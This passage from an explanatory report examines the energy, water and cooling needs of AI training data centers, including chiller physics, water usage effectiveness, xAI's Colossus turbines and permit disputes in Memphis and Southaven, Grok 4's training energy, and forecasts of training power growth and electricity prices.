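$$\frac{\text{electricity}}{\text{heat moved}}\ \geq\ \frac{T_{\text{hot}}-T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{cold}}}$$

The temperatures are in kelvins, which start at absolute zero, so 0 degrees Celsius is about 273 kelvins. Chilling water to 10 degrees Celsius when the hot side is at 40 takes energy equal to at least 30/283, or 10.6 percent, of the heat moved. Chilling it to 25 degrees takes at least 15/298, or 5 percent. Real chillers use several times the minimum, but they also use less energy when the water is warmer. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* cites an industry estimate that each degree of warmer water saves about 4 percent of cooling energy costs. If that held over 10 degrees, the saving would be about a third.

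Zhang and colleagues simulated liquid cooling with weather data from 57 cities in 19 climate zones to find the lowest coolant temperature at which a site could run without chillers for at least 99.5 percent of the year. Coolant at 33 degrees was warm enough in every zone with evaporative towers, while dry coolers required 49 degrees. At 45 degrees, dry coolers met the target on 77 percent of the world's land area.

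Masanet's simpler rule of thumb is that a dry cooler can supply 45-degree coolant if the outside air is no warmer than 40 degrees, which allows a total gap of 5 degrees. The example above has a 5-degree gap at the dry cooler and another in the CDU, so the limit falls to 35 degrees. Many places exceed that on summer afternoons, so whether a site needs chillers can depend on the design of its heat exchangers.

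In the simulation, liquid systems used 25 to 56 percent less cooling energy than air systems at typical temperatures (25 degrees for air, 30 for coolant). Zhang and colleagues calculate that a current liquid-cooled site that needs no chillers could reach a PUE of 1.07 to 1.08. These are modeled best-practice values for a site with very efficient electrical equipment.

*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates an average power usage effectiveness of 1.145 for US facilities that served AI equipment in 2024. This figure is also modeled. At that ratio, a 120-kilowatt rack needs about 17 kilowatts more for cooling, electrical losses and other overhead. The report projects a slight improvement, to 1.136, by 2030. Epoch AI's much higher overhead, 29 percent of total power, is for a site at maximum load.

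Warmer coolant can lower a site's PUE while raising its total energy use. Hotter transistors leak more current, so the servers draw more power for the same work, and the extra power is classed as computing in PUE, as server fan power is. Suppose warmer coolant lowers a site's PUE from 1.08 to 1.07 but raises the servers' power by 2 percent. Total consumption then rises by about 1 percent. Zhang and colleagues found that the coolant temperature with the lowest total energy use differs from the one with the lowest PUE, and that it depends on the climate.

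### The trade between water and electricity

An evaporative tower uses little electricity but a lot of water. At 30 degrees, evaporating a liter of water absorbs about 2.4 million joules, or two thirds of a kilowatt-hour, so removing 1 kilowatt-hour of heat takes about 1.5 liters. If evaporation removed all the heat from a 120-kilowatt rack, the tower would use about 180 liters per hour, or more than 4,000 liters a day.

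The usual measure is water usage effectiveness (WUE):

$$\text{WUE}=\frac{\text{liters of water used on site}}{\text{kilowatt-hours used by the computing equipment}}$$

A lower WUE is better, despite the name. NVIDIA says conventional cooling towers use roughly 2.6 million gallons of water per megawatt per year, which works out to a WUE of 1.1. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, evaporative systems ranged from 0.38 to 2.63. Values below 1.5 are possible because part of the heat leaves by warming the air, especially in cold weather. Values can be higher in hot, dry places because the water also has to cool the incoming air, and a running chiller adds its own heat.

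Water "used" can mean withdrawal, which is all the water a site takes in, or consumption, which is the part it doesn't return, mostly because it evaporates. Evaporation leaves minerals behind in a cooling tower, so operators regularly drain some of the water and replace it. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates that US data centers consume about 75 percent of the water they withdraw. At that ratio, a site with a WUE of 1.5 by consumption would have a WUE of 2.0 by withdrawal.

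Companies don't all define water usage effectiveness (WUE) the same way. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a study funded by Amazon Web Services, compared the figures published by the twenty largest operators. Seven published no WUE, and some of the others didn't state which definition they used. Amazon reported the lowest value and Meta the second lowest. These values are averages over all of a company's sites, so they are a poor guide to the WUE of any one training cluster.

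Closed loops and dry coolers avoid nearly all of this water consumption. However, calling a whole site "closed loop" can be misleading. The coolant in the GB200 rack always circulates in a closed loop, which the operator fills once, but the rack can pass its heat to an evaporative tower that uses thousands of liters of water a day. NVIDIA advertises the rack as 300 times more water-efficient than air-cooled systems, but a saving of that size depends on the equipment outdoors. The rack tolerates warm coolant, which makes dry coolers practical in more places.

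Cooling systems that use less water usually use more electricity. Han and colleagues quote a technology company's estimate that evaporative cooling at its new campuses in Louisiana reduces electricity demand at the summer peak by 25 to 35 percent compared with dry cooling. A peak figure from a hot, humid state is a poor guide to the rest of the year, but peak demand determines how large a grid connection the site needs.

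The trade-off largely disappears when the coolant is warm enough. In the simulations, dry coolers with 49-degree coolant used less energy than evaporative towers with 33-degree coolant, since neither needed a chiller. That comparison covers only the cooling system, not the additional power that hotter servers draw.

### Water at the site and water at the power station

Power stations use water too. Many coal, gas and nuclear plants evaporate it for cooling, and hydroelectric reservoirs lose it to evaporation. In 2024, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centers used 17 billion gallons on site in 2023 and that generating their electricity used another 211 billion, according to Briefly's *Tech companies rarely reveal exactly how much water their data centers use*. The laboratory's June 2026 update revised its electricity estimates but not its water estimates.

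US data centers used about 168 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, by the laboratory's revised figures, so this comes to roughly 0.4 liters of water per kilowatt-hour on site and almost 5 at power stations and reservoirs. A site that saves water can therefore increase water use elsewhere, as *Data center cooling choices shift water impacts across the grid* (2026) points out.

Suppose dry coolers and chillers replace a cooling tower with a WUE of 1.1 and use an additional 0.15 kilowatt-hours for each kilowatt-hour of computing. At the national average, generating that electricity uses about 0.7 liters of water, which cancels nearly two thirds of the saving. If the additional electricity came from wind or solar power, which need almost no water, the site would keep nearly all of the saving. The power station's location also matters, because the river it draws on may be far away and may or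 may not have water to spare.

These national totals are very uncertain, especially the indirect part. Masanet reviewed 31 studies of data center water use and showed that differences in their methods could change the US result by a factor of about 24. Many did not explain how they treated hydroelectric reservoirs. A reservoir may also serve irrigation, flood control and recreation, so analysts have to decide how much of its evaporation to attribute to electricity.

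In the latest projection of on-site water use, Han and colleagues expect US data centers to withdraw 80 to 150 billion gallons in 2030 and consume 60 to 110 billion if the industry keeps using as much water per unit of computing as in 2024. That would be about 1 percent of all withdrawals from public water systems, but 4 to 7 percent of consumption, because most other customers return nearly all their water as sewage. Large improvements in efficiency could halve these amounts.

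Data centers can use a large share of a local water supply even if their share of national water use is small. Zhang and colleagues cite Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, which used 355 million gallons in 2021, or 29 percent of the city's water. They also cite a group of data centers in Iowa that used 6 percent of their district's water in one month while OpenAI was training GPT-4 there.

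Annual totals also don't show peak water use. Some sites evaporate water only in hot weather, for example with adiabatic coolers, which are dry coolers that wet the incoming air when it gets too warm. Such a site can have an excellent annual WUE and still need a lot of water on the hottest days, when other users' demand is also high. Han and colleagues found that data centers' water use on the peak day was often six times the daily average, and sometimes more than ten times.

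Water utilities have to build enough pipes and treatment plants for the day of highest demand. Han and colleagues estimate that US data centers will need 697 to 1,451 million gallons per day of new capacity by 2030 if they keep using water as they did in 2024. New York City's average supply is about 1,000 million gallons per day. One planned data center in Indiana is allocated 8 million gallons per day, but may be unable to run at full capacity until a new project delivers that water in 2031.

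### When the flow stops

A liquid-cooled chip can overheat within seconds if its coolant stops flowing. If a cold plate contains 1 kilogram of copper and 50 milliliters of coolant, warming them by one degree Celsius takes about 600 joules. A GPU that continues to produce 1,200 watts of heat would warm them by 2 degrees per second, so a GPU running 20 degrees below its temperature limit would reach that limit in about ten seconds.

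The rack has more time if the facility water stops but the coolant pumps still work, because the whole loop warms up together. With 100 liters of coolant per rack, 120 kilowatts would heat the loop by one degree every 3.5 seconds, so it would take a little over a minute to warm by the same 20 degrees. Diesel generators can take much of that time to start, so the pumps need batteries. Vertiv's design has two sets of backup power supplies for the cooling system, either of which can run it alone. Supermicro's in-rack CDU has two pumps, and a technician can replace one while the other runs.

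When a GPU gets too hot, it throttles to prevent damage, lowering its clock speed and therefore its power. At 600 watts, the cold plate in the example would warm at half the rate. Throttling delays overheating but cannot replace the coolant flow, and if the temperature keeps rising, the GPU has to shut down.

Partial failures can be harder to notice. If a clogged filter halves the flow through a tray, the coolant warms by 20 degrees instead of 10, and the GPUs may throttle without stopping. In synchronous training, one clogged filter can therefore slow a job running on thousands of chips.

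Liquid cooling adds the risk of leaks. The rack distributes its power at about 50 volts, so at 120 kilowatts it carries about 2,400 amperes close to pipes full of a liquid that can conduct electricity. Each of the 27 trays needs one connection for incoming coolant and another for outgoing, so there are at least 54 couplings per rack. NVIDIA mounts them so that they connect when a technician slides a tray in. The company's contribution to the Open Compute Project, which shares hardware designs, describes a floating mount that lets the couplings align themselves. The rack also has leak detection, so that operators can act before a small leak damages the equipment.

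### Vera Rubin: twice the power and no fans

NVIDIA says the Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to the GB200 and GB300 racks, is now in full production. It also has 72 GPUs but needs about twice as much power. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* plans for 227 kilowatts of cooling per rack, and *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, from the server maker 2CRSi, gives a range of roughly 190 to 230 kilowatts or more. At 227 kilowatts, the rack needs 5.4 liters of water per second if the water warms by 10 degrees. A 1.3-megawatt CDU could cool eleven GB300 racks but only five Vera Rubin racks.

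NVIDIA says that the coolant may enter the rack at up to 45 degrees and leaves at about 55. The hot water was not new, though news coverage emphasized it. Huang said in a January 2026 speech, quoted in Fierce Network's *Supercomputers can stay chill with hot water says Nvidia*, that the previous generation used water of the same temperature.

NVIDIA did change the rest of the rack. Cold plates now also cover the network cards and the other parts that used to need air cooling, so the rack has no fans. This change affects the need for chillers more than the coolant temperature does. In a GB200 rack, the GPUs could run on 45-degree coolant, but the network cards and storage still released about 20 kilowatts of heat into a room that had to stay much cooler. On a hot day, the room air needed refrigeration whatever the coolant temperature.

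Vertiv's site design for the GB200 includes chillers. Schneider Electric (2025) published a site design for the GB200 that uses adiabatic coolers and another for the GB300 that uses chillers supplying unusually warm water.

NVIDIA's reference design for Vera Rubin uses dry coolers and, according to the company, "has zero water consumption." Its head of cooling says some climates might need chillers for about 1 percent of the year, or 88 hours. NVIDIA also acknowledges that conditions in Phoenix are very different from those in the Scottish Highlands. Any supporting racks of air-cooled servers would still need cool air.

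Operators don't have to follow that design, and water may be cheaper where it is plentiful. Supermicro's blueprints for the same rack include 1-megawatt cooling towers. The company allots 5 megawatts to a group of 16 racks. The racks need 227 kilowatts each, or 3.6 megawatts in total, and the rest has to cover storage, networking, cooling and a reserve.

Fierce Network reports that NVIDIA announced 600 kilowatts per rack for Rubin Ultra, due in the second half of 2027. If the cooling water warmed by 10 degrees Celsius, such a rack would need more than 14 liters per second, about as much as five GB200 racks.

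Removing heat from the chips themselves should still be possible. A GB200-generation GPU gives off roughly 75 watts per square centimeter of silicon. Zhang and colleagues describe a laboratory device with microscopic water channels that removed 3,000 watts per square centimeter, while its pump used less than 1 watt per square centimeter.

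## Colossus, the site where Grok 4 was trained

In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI built a data center called Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI brought 140 megawatts online there in 122 days, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026). It used at least 100,000 H100s at the site to train Grok 3 and Grok 4, the language models it released in 2025. According to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that EPRI, the power industry's research institute, wrote with Epoch AI, the site's peak power was around 150 megawatts, and it is unlikely that any earlier model took much more power to train. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 two years before on a cluster that drew 22 megawatts.

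The first stage of Colossus needed power equal to 5 percent of the Memphis utility's peak demand. A customer of that size normally waits for new lines and substations, but xAI brought in gas turbines and generated much of the power itself.

### Turbines first, permits later

xAI began installing turbines shortly after local officials announced the project in June 2024, according to *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* by the Southern Environmental Law Center. The center represents opponents of the turbines, so its timeline is one side's account. In August 2024 the county health department had no permits for the turbines on file. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. Aerial photographs from April showed 35, and when the mayor said that only 15 were running, thermal images showed heat from more than 30.

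The health department said that temporary turbines didn't need a permit. In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, gave notice that it would sue, and xAI removed the turbines that its permit application didn't cover. The department approved the other 15 on July 2. The Tri-State Defender reports that these have selective catalytic reduction, which uses ammonia and a catalyst to turn nitrogen oxides in the exhaust into nitrogen and water.

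The NAACP and a local group appealed, and in December 2025 the county's air pollution board voted 6 to 1 to end the appeal. According to SELC, the board dismissed it as moot and did not rule that the earlier turbines had been legal. A month later, the US Environmental Protection Agency said that even portable and temporary turbines require permits.

### How much the air changed

The heat in a gas turbine makes nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine into nitrogen oxides. One of them, nitrogen dioxide, aggravates respiratory diseases. For an article in TIME, researchers at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, used public satellite data from NASA and the European Space Agency to compare nitrogen dioxide in South Memphis before and after June 2024. The average concentration rose by 3 percent, and peak concentrations immediately around the data center rose by 79 percent.

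A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the turbines from the effects of changes in weather, traffic or other industry. Peaks are particularly sensitive to weather, because a few windless days can produce them. Satellites also measure the gas in the whole column of air below them, which is only a rough guide to what people breathe at ground level. The increase near the site is consistent with the turbines being a cause, but the 3 percent average could easily have come from something else.

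Researchers at the University of Memphis reached a more reassuring result by modeling how the turbines' emissions would spread to Boxtown, a neighborhood 2.5 miles from the site, and Riverview, 6.8 miles away. According to a summary of the study in The Mainstream (2025), nitrogen dioxide stayed below national standards, and fine particles rose by about 1 percent from levels that were already high. Satellite data and two days of measurements in June 2025 agreed with the model.

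Two days are too few to catch rare peaks. The model also relied on what xAI had said about its turbines, a condition stated in the headline of The Daily Memphian's *Professor says xAI turbines don’t affect air quality if company’s claims are true*. Separate tests by the city found no dangerous pollution, but critics questioned how the city had carried them out, according to a report quoted in 512 Pixels' *‘Memphis Community Against Pollution’ Launching Air Quality Tests*.

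The two university studies are compatible. Nitrogen dioxide can rise sharply next to a site on some days and still stay below the legal limit several miles away. The evidence supports a local increase but is much too limited to show how large it was at ground level or whether it made anyone ill.

### Colossus 2 and the Southaven power plant

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI early in 2026 and now calls it SpaceXAI. In May, SpaceX agreed to provide all of the original site, which was built to train Grok and is now called Colossus 1, to its competitor Anthropic. According to Anthropic's announcement, quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity*, the deal covers more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 GPUs and will improve capacity for paying Claude subscribers. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) estimates the site's IT power at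 340 megawatts and its capital cost at $12.9 billion.

SpaceXAI now trains Grok at Colossus 2, in Memphis just north of the Mississippi state line. Its main power plant is across the line in Southaven. xAI again started with turbines on trailers. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that the turbines needed no air permits because they were mobile and each would stay for less than a year.

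The NAACP sued in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution. According to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, the complaint covers at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of 495 megawatts and potential emissions of about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that by July state regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines, more than twice as many as the company had acknowledged. The plant's capacity had reached about 1,775 megawatts.

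The Memphis studies provide little information about air quality in Southaven, which had about twice as many turbines as Colossus 1. The nearest homes are half a mile from the turbines, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by Earthjustice, whose lawyers represent the NAACP. WPLN, a public radio station in Nashville, reports that the turbines produce more nitrogen oxides than any other facility in Tennessee, Mississippi or Arkansas.

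In June 2026 the US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that a shutdown would threaten AI innovation and national security. Judge Debra Brown let the department join the case but ruled in October that the department could not end the suit. The department then filed its own claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that it can (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). On October 30 Brown also rejected xAI's request for dismissal. She found that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under the state's rules and that the regulator's advice does not bind the court. The case can now proceed, but no court has yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

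The company has partly prevailed in other disputes. In March, Mississippi approved a permit for 41 permanent turbines at Southaven, and the state's permit board upheld it after a two-day hearing in November, according to Ireland's *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (2026). In July, the company agreed to remove all 69 temporary turbines there, Nguyen reports in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027* (2026). It also faces state penalties for starting construction at Southaven without permits that Mississippi requires to prevent water pollution. The company told investors the penalties could reach $6.1 million, according to Daily Press' *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* (2026).

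Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reported on December 1 that Colossus 2 had also connected to the grid of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the region's federal power company. Musk says the link adds almost 1 gigawatt. TVA has given no figure, and the last approval it documented was for more than 100 megawatts, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026).

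The company has also installed large batteries. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center hub* reports 720 Tesla Megapacks, each about the size of a shipping container, in a satellite image from July. Such batteries could absorb the power swings of synchronized training, which turbines handle poorly.

### Grok 4's electricity

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours, about 60 times the estimate for pretraining the larger Apertus 1.0 model. It starts from 246 million H100-hours and assumes that each GPU's 700 watts need another 103 percent for the rest of the computing equipment, that the PUE is 1.2, and that average power is three quarters of the peak:

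$$246\ \text{million hours}\times 700\ \text{watts}\times 2.03\times 1.2\times 0.75\approx 315\ \text{gigawatt-hours}$$

The size of the site gives a simple check. If Colossus drew 140 megawatts for 90 days, it used

$$140\ \text{megawatts}\times 90\times 24\ \text{hours}\approx 302\ \text{gigawatt-hours}$$

The close match is partly luck, because xAI has not published the length of the run and the site would not have drawn its full capacity all the time. On 100,000 GPUs, 246 million GPU-hours would take 102 days. Epoch AI's factors give a plausible average of about 1,280 watts per GPU. The H100 servers that Newkirk and colleagues measured would need about 1,330 watts per GPU, assuming the same PUE and a typical allowance for network equipment.

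The number of GPU-hours is the weakest part of the energy estimate. Epoch AI derived it from xAI's often vague public statements about Grok 3 and from assumptions about how much more computing Grok 4 took. An error in that number would change the energy estimate by the same proportion, and a calculation from the site's capacity would not reveal it.

Ostrovsky compares the run's energy to what a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year, counting all energy, including gasoline, heating fuel and industrial fuel. The United States uses 94 quadrillion British thermal units a year, or about 81,000 kilowatt-hours per person, so the run's 310 gigawatt-hours would cover about 3,800 people. The same amount would supply home electricity to about 29,000 households for a year, at Ostrovsky's figure of 29 kilowatt-hours a day for an average household.

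The comparison with the town also counts energy inconsistently, because national totals include the heat that power stations waste, while the figure for Grok 4 covers only electricity. If gas turbines turn 35 to 40 percent of their fuel's energy into electricity, the energy in the fuel for Grok 4 would match the total energy use of roughly 10,000 people.

Epoch AI's estimate of water use, about 750 million liters, is much rougher. A quarter of that water is for producing gas and generating power. Epoch AI calculated the rest by multiplying the run's electricity use by 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour, an average across data centers. The evaporative systems that Zhang and colleagues simulated would have used about 100 to 680 million liters for a run of this size, and dry coolers almost none.

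Epoch AI estimates emissions of about 154,000 tons of carbon dioxide by multiplying the electricity used by 0.49 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, a typical value for gas power. Small turbines on trailers usually burn more gas per kilowatt-hour than large gas plants, so the electricity that came from them probably caused higher emissions per kilowatt-hour than this value. Power from the TVA grid, which includes nuclear and hydroelectric plants, would have been cleaner.

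### What the run cost

At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, a fairly low industrial price, 302 gigawatt-hours cost about $18 million. EPRI cites an estimate of $7 billion for the cluster at that stage, nearly 400 times as much. But if the cluster stays in use for four years, a 90-day run uses up about a sixteenth of its value, or $430 million, and the electricity adds only about 4 percent to that.

Epoch AI's estimate of the total cost is similar, at $490 million. One of its two methods multiplies the GPU-hours by a rental price of about $2 an hour, and the other adds up depreciation and electricity. Epoch assumes power cost between 8 and 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, which would put the electricity at $25 to $62 million, or at most about an eighth of the total.

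As with Apertus, the figures for the final run leave out the work that led up to it. Companies also abandon runs that go badly and train models they never release. Ostrovsky reports that final training runs made up less than a quarter of the computing that OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, used for research and development.

If xAI worked the same way, its research and development around Grok 4 would have used over 1,200 gigawatt-hours. This is only an illustration, because xAI has published no such breakdown and some of its experiments would have served later models too.

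### Why power doubles every year

The computation for the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2018. Power has grown more slowly, because chips do more work per joule and because runs last longer. A longer run does not save energy, but it spreads the same energy over more days, so a smaller cluster is enough. EPRI gives an example in which computation quadruples, runs become 26 percent longer and chips become 40 percent more efficient:

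$$\frac{4}{1.26\times 1.4}\approx 2.27$$

Direct estimates of the power used to train the leading models show nearly the same growth, a factor of 2.2 a year from 2018 to 2025. The energy used per run grows faster than the power, because spreading the training over a longer time reduces the power needed but not the energy. In the example, energy grows by a factor of 4 / 1.4, or almost 2.9, a year.

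From these trends, Epoch AI and EPRI forecast in August 2025 that the largest training run of 2030 would draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts. They assumed the following annual growth:

| | In the past | Until 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Computation for a run | 4 to 5 times | 4 to 5 times |
| Work per joule | 26 to 40 percent | 33 to 52 percent |
| Length of a run | 26 to 50 percent | 10 to 20 percent |
| Power for a run | 2.2 times | 2.2 to 2.9 times |

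The 33 percent figure for efficiency is the average of two earlier trends. The higher figure adds a one-time doubling over five years, in case developers switch from 16-bit to 8-bit training. Power might grow faster than before because runs may stop getting longer, in which case the extra computation has to come from larger clusters. Many runs already take more than 100 days, and a company that trains for much longer risks releasing a model that competitors have overtaken.

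EPRI acknowledges that this step is the weakest in the forecast. A company that can't lengthen its runs may do less computing instead. More efficient chips might also lead companies to train larger models rather than use less power. The lower end of the range avoids these problems because it only extends the past growth in power.

The forecast also depends on its starting point. If power grows 2.2 times a year, it multiplies by about 52 in five years. Starting from Colossus's 150 megawatts, it would reach almost 8 gigawatts, twice the lower end of the forecast. The forecast apparently starts from the general trend among leading models, and Colossus was well above that trend.

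Cost could end the trend before electricity supply does. EPRI cites a finding that the cost of frontier training grows by a factor of 2.4 each year. At that rate, the cost of a cluster would rise from $7 billion to over $550 billion in five years. EPRI expects growth in computation to slow by the 2030s at the latest, and its forecast does not model whether anyone could supply the power.

### The largest sites in November 2026

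Three sites were each several times the size of the original Colossus by November 2026, according to Epoch AI. Its estimates of IT power rest on satellite images, permits, visible cooling equipment and, where possible, the number of chips. About 80 percent of them should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and the last column applies that factor:

| Site | User | IT power (megawatts) | Likely range |
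|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,037 | 740 to 1,450 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 946 | 680 to 1,320 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 | 590 to 1,150 |

The ranges overlap so much that the order could be different. Including cooling and electrical losses would also change it. Epoch AI usually adds 20 percent for these losses at large cloud companies such as Amazon and 40 percent at others, which would bring New Carlisle's total to about 1,240 megawatts and Colossus 2's to about 1,320.

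That figure for Colossus 2 helps explain the size of the Southaven plant. With 1,775 megawatts of turbines, the plant could lose a quarter of its capacity to repairs or breakdowns and still supply the whole site. A site on the public grid can rely on other power stations for backup.

All these numbers are capacities, the most power a site's computing equipment can draw, and a single training run may not use all of it. Companies also run experiments and answer users' requests at these sites, and Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training and these two other uses each made up about a third of AI's power demand. If the largest training run's power draw grew at the usual rate from 150 megawatts in 2025, it would reach about 330 megawatts in 2026, or a third of New Carlisle's capacity.

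The capacity of the largest site has grown at nearly the same pace as the power for training runs. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown by a factor of 2.3 a year. The largest site under construction that it tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

### Will power limit training?

Gaffney describes power as the constraint on new AI data centers. Colossus 2 is an example, since the grid couldn't supply it in time. If trends continue, a single training run could need more than 7 gigawatts by the end of the decade, about the capacity of the largest power plant in the United States.

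Several analysts at Epoch AI think power is less of a bottleneck than most people believe. Electricity is a small part of the cost of training, so a company that can afford the chips can afford to pay far more than usual for power. Cleanview, an energy-data firm that Gaffney cites, estimates that an AI data center brings in $10 to $12 million a year per megawatt. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, a megawatt of power costs about $530,000 a year. Even at five times that price, electricity would take only about a quarter of the revenue, so a company that waits two years for a cheap grid connection loses much more in revenue than it saves on electricity.

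Colossus shows that this can work, but its 122-day construction is a misleading guide to how fast others could build, because the turbines started running before they had permits. The county took almost six months to approve the 15 turbines in Memphis, longer than the whole construction, and Mississippi took eight weeks to approve the 41 in Southaven. Waiting for approval would have added that time, and a company that didn't wait would now have to expect a lawsuit.

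Forecasts for SpaceX differ. In *Elon Is Doing It Again* (2026), Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel of SemiAnalysis write that the company aims to have about 13 gigawatts in 2027. They call this possible and have identified sites for more than 9 gigawatts, of which 3.6 are under construction. The Information's *SpaceX Overhauls Data Center Build-Out, Potentially Slowing Expansion* reports that a new management team of rocket engineers has abandoned the hurried approach used at the first site. There is good reason to doubt the 13-gigawatt target, since only 3.6 gigawatts are under construction.

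Ostrovsky thinks the American power supply will probably keep up with the total demand from AI. According to Epoch AI, the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts at full load, about as much as New York State at its peak. Ostrovsky writes that AI data centers in the United States alone could reach 100 gigawatts by 2030, compared with an average of 120 gigawatts for all of American industry in 2025. American power generation has been flat for decades, but so has demand, so the lack of growth doesn't show that the country can't build more capacity.

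Some of that power might come from better use of the existing grid. Grid companies build for the few hours of highest demand, so much of their equipment is partly idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that if data centers cut their yearly consumption by 0.25 percent, all of it at peak times, the grid would have room for another 76 gigawatts. A cut of that size is equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year. Training can tolerate such pauses better than a service with waiting users can, but expensive chips would sit idle.

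### One run across several sites

A developer can also avoid the limits of a single site by splitting a run among several. Google trained Gemini Ultra this way, and EPRI reports that companies have synchronized training between data centers 15 to 50 miles apart. In the simplest arrangement, every site holds a full copy of the model and processes its own part of each batch. The sites then combine their gradients, as GPUs do within a cluster.

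Distance causes little delay. A signal in optical fiber covers 3,000 kilometers in about 15 milliseconds, while a training step can last several seconds. The amount of data is a bigger problem. For a model with a trillion weights, 16-bit gradients take up 2 terabytes. Sending them once during a six-second step requires a connection of about 2.7 trillion bits per second, equal to nearly 50 of the InfiniBand links that Coates and colleagues used between their servers in 2013. Such a connection is expensive over long distances but cheap compared with a data center that costs billions of dollars. Sending gradients less often, or compressing them, would reduce the expense but might make the model worse.

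Epoch AI has sketched a 10-gigawatt training run split across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometers. Each site would need a little over 800 megawatts, about as much as the computing equipment at Abilene can already draw. Epoch AI still expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first, because one site is simpler to run. Splitting a run lets the developer draw on several power plants and parts of the grid, which helps where the local connection limits the power supply. It does not reduce the total power the run needs, so it does not help with a national shortage.

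### Electricity prices

Data centers can raise or lower other customers' electricity bills. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on its grid and sells 2 billion kilowatt-hours, so the grid adds 5 cents to the price of each. If a data center buys another 1 billion kilowatt-hours over the existing lines, this grid charge falls to 3.3 cents. If the utility also has to spend $80 million a year on new lines, and all customers share the cost equally, the charge rises to 6 cents. If the data center pays for the new lines itself, the other customers still pay less than before.

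Until recently, the evidence linked growing electricity demand to lower prices. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which found that states where demand grew tended to have lower average retail prices. In Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, where data centers use a large share of the power, prices often rose less than the national average between 2020 and 2025. These are correlations, and they may arise partly because companies like to build where power is cheap.

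Wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76 percent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The region's independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase, or about 19 percentage points, to data centers. Critics blame the grid operator's demand forecasts, which affect prices there before any new data center opens. Texas also has a lot of new demand from data centers but relies less on forecasts, and its prices rose only about as much as the national average.

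Wholesale prices are only part of a household's bill, which also covers local lines and changes more slowly, so the 76 percent doesn't translate directly into higher bills. The effect on households also depends on how regulators divide the cost of new lines and power plants. If a utility builds them for a data center that then closes early or never opens, the remaining customers may have to pay for equipment they don't need.
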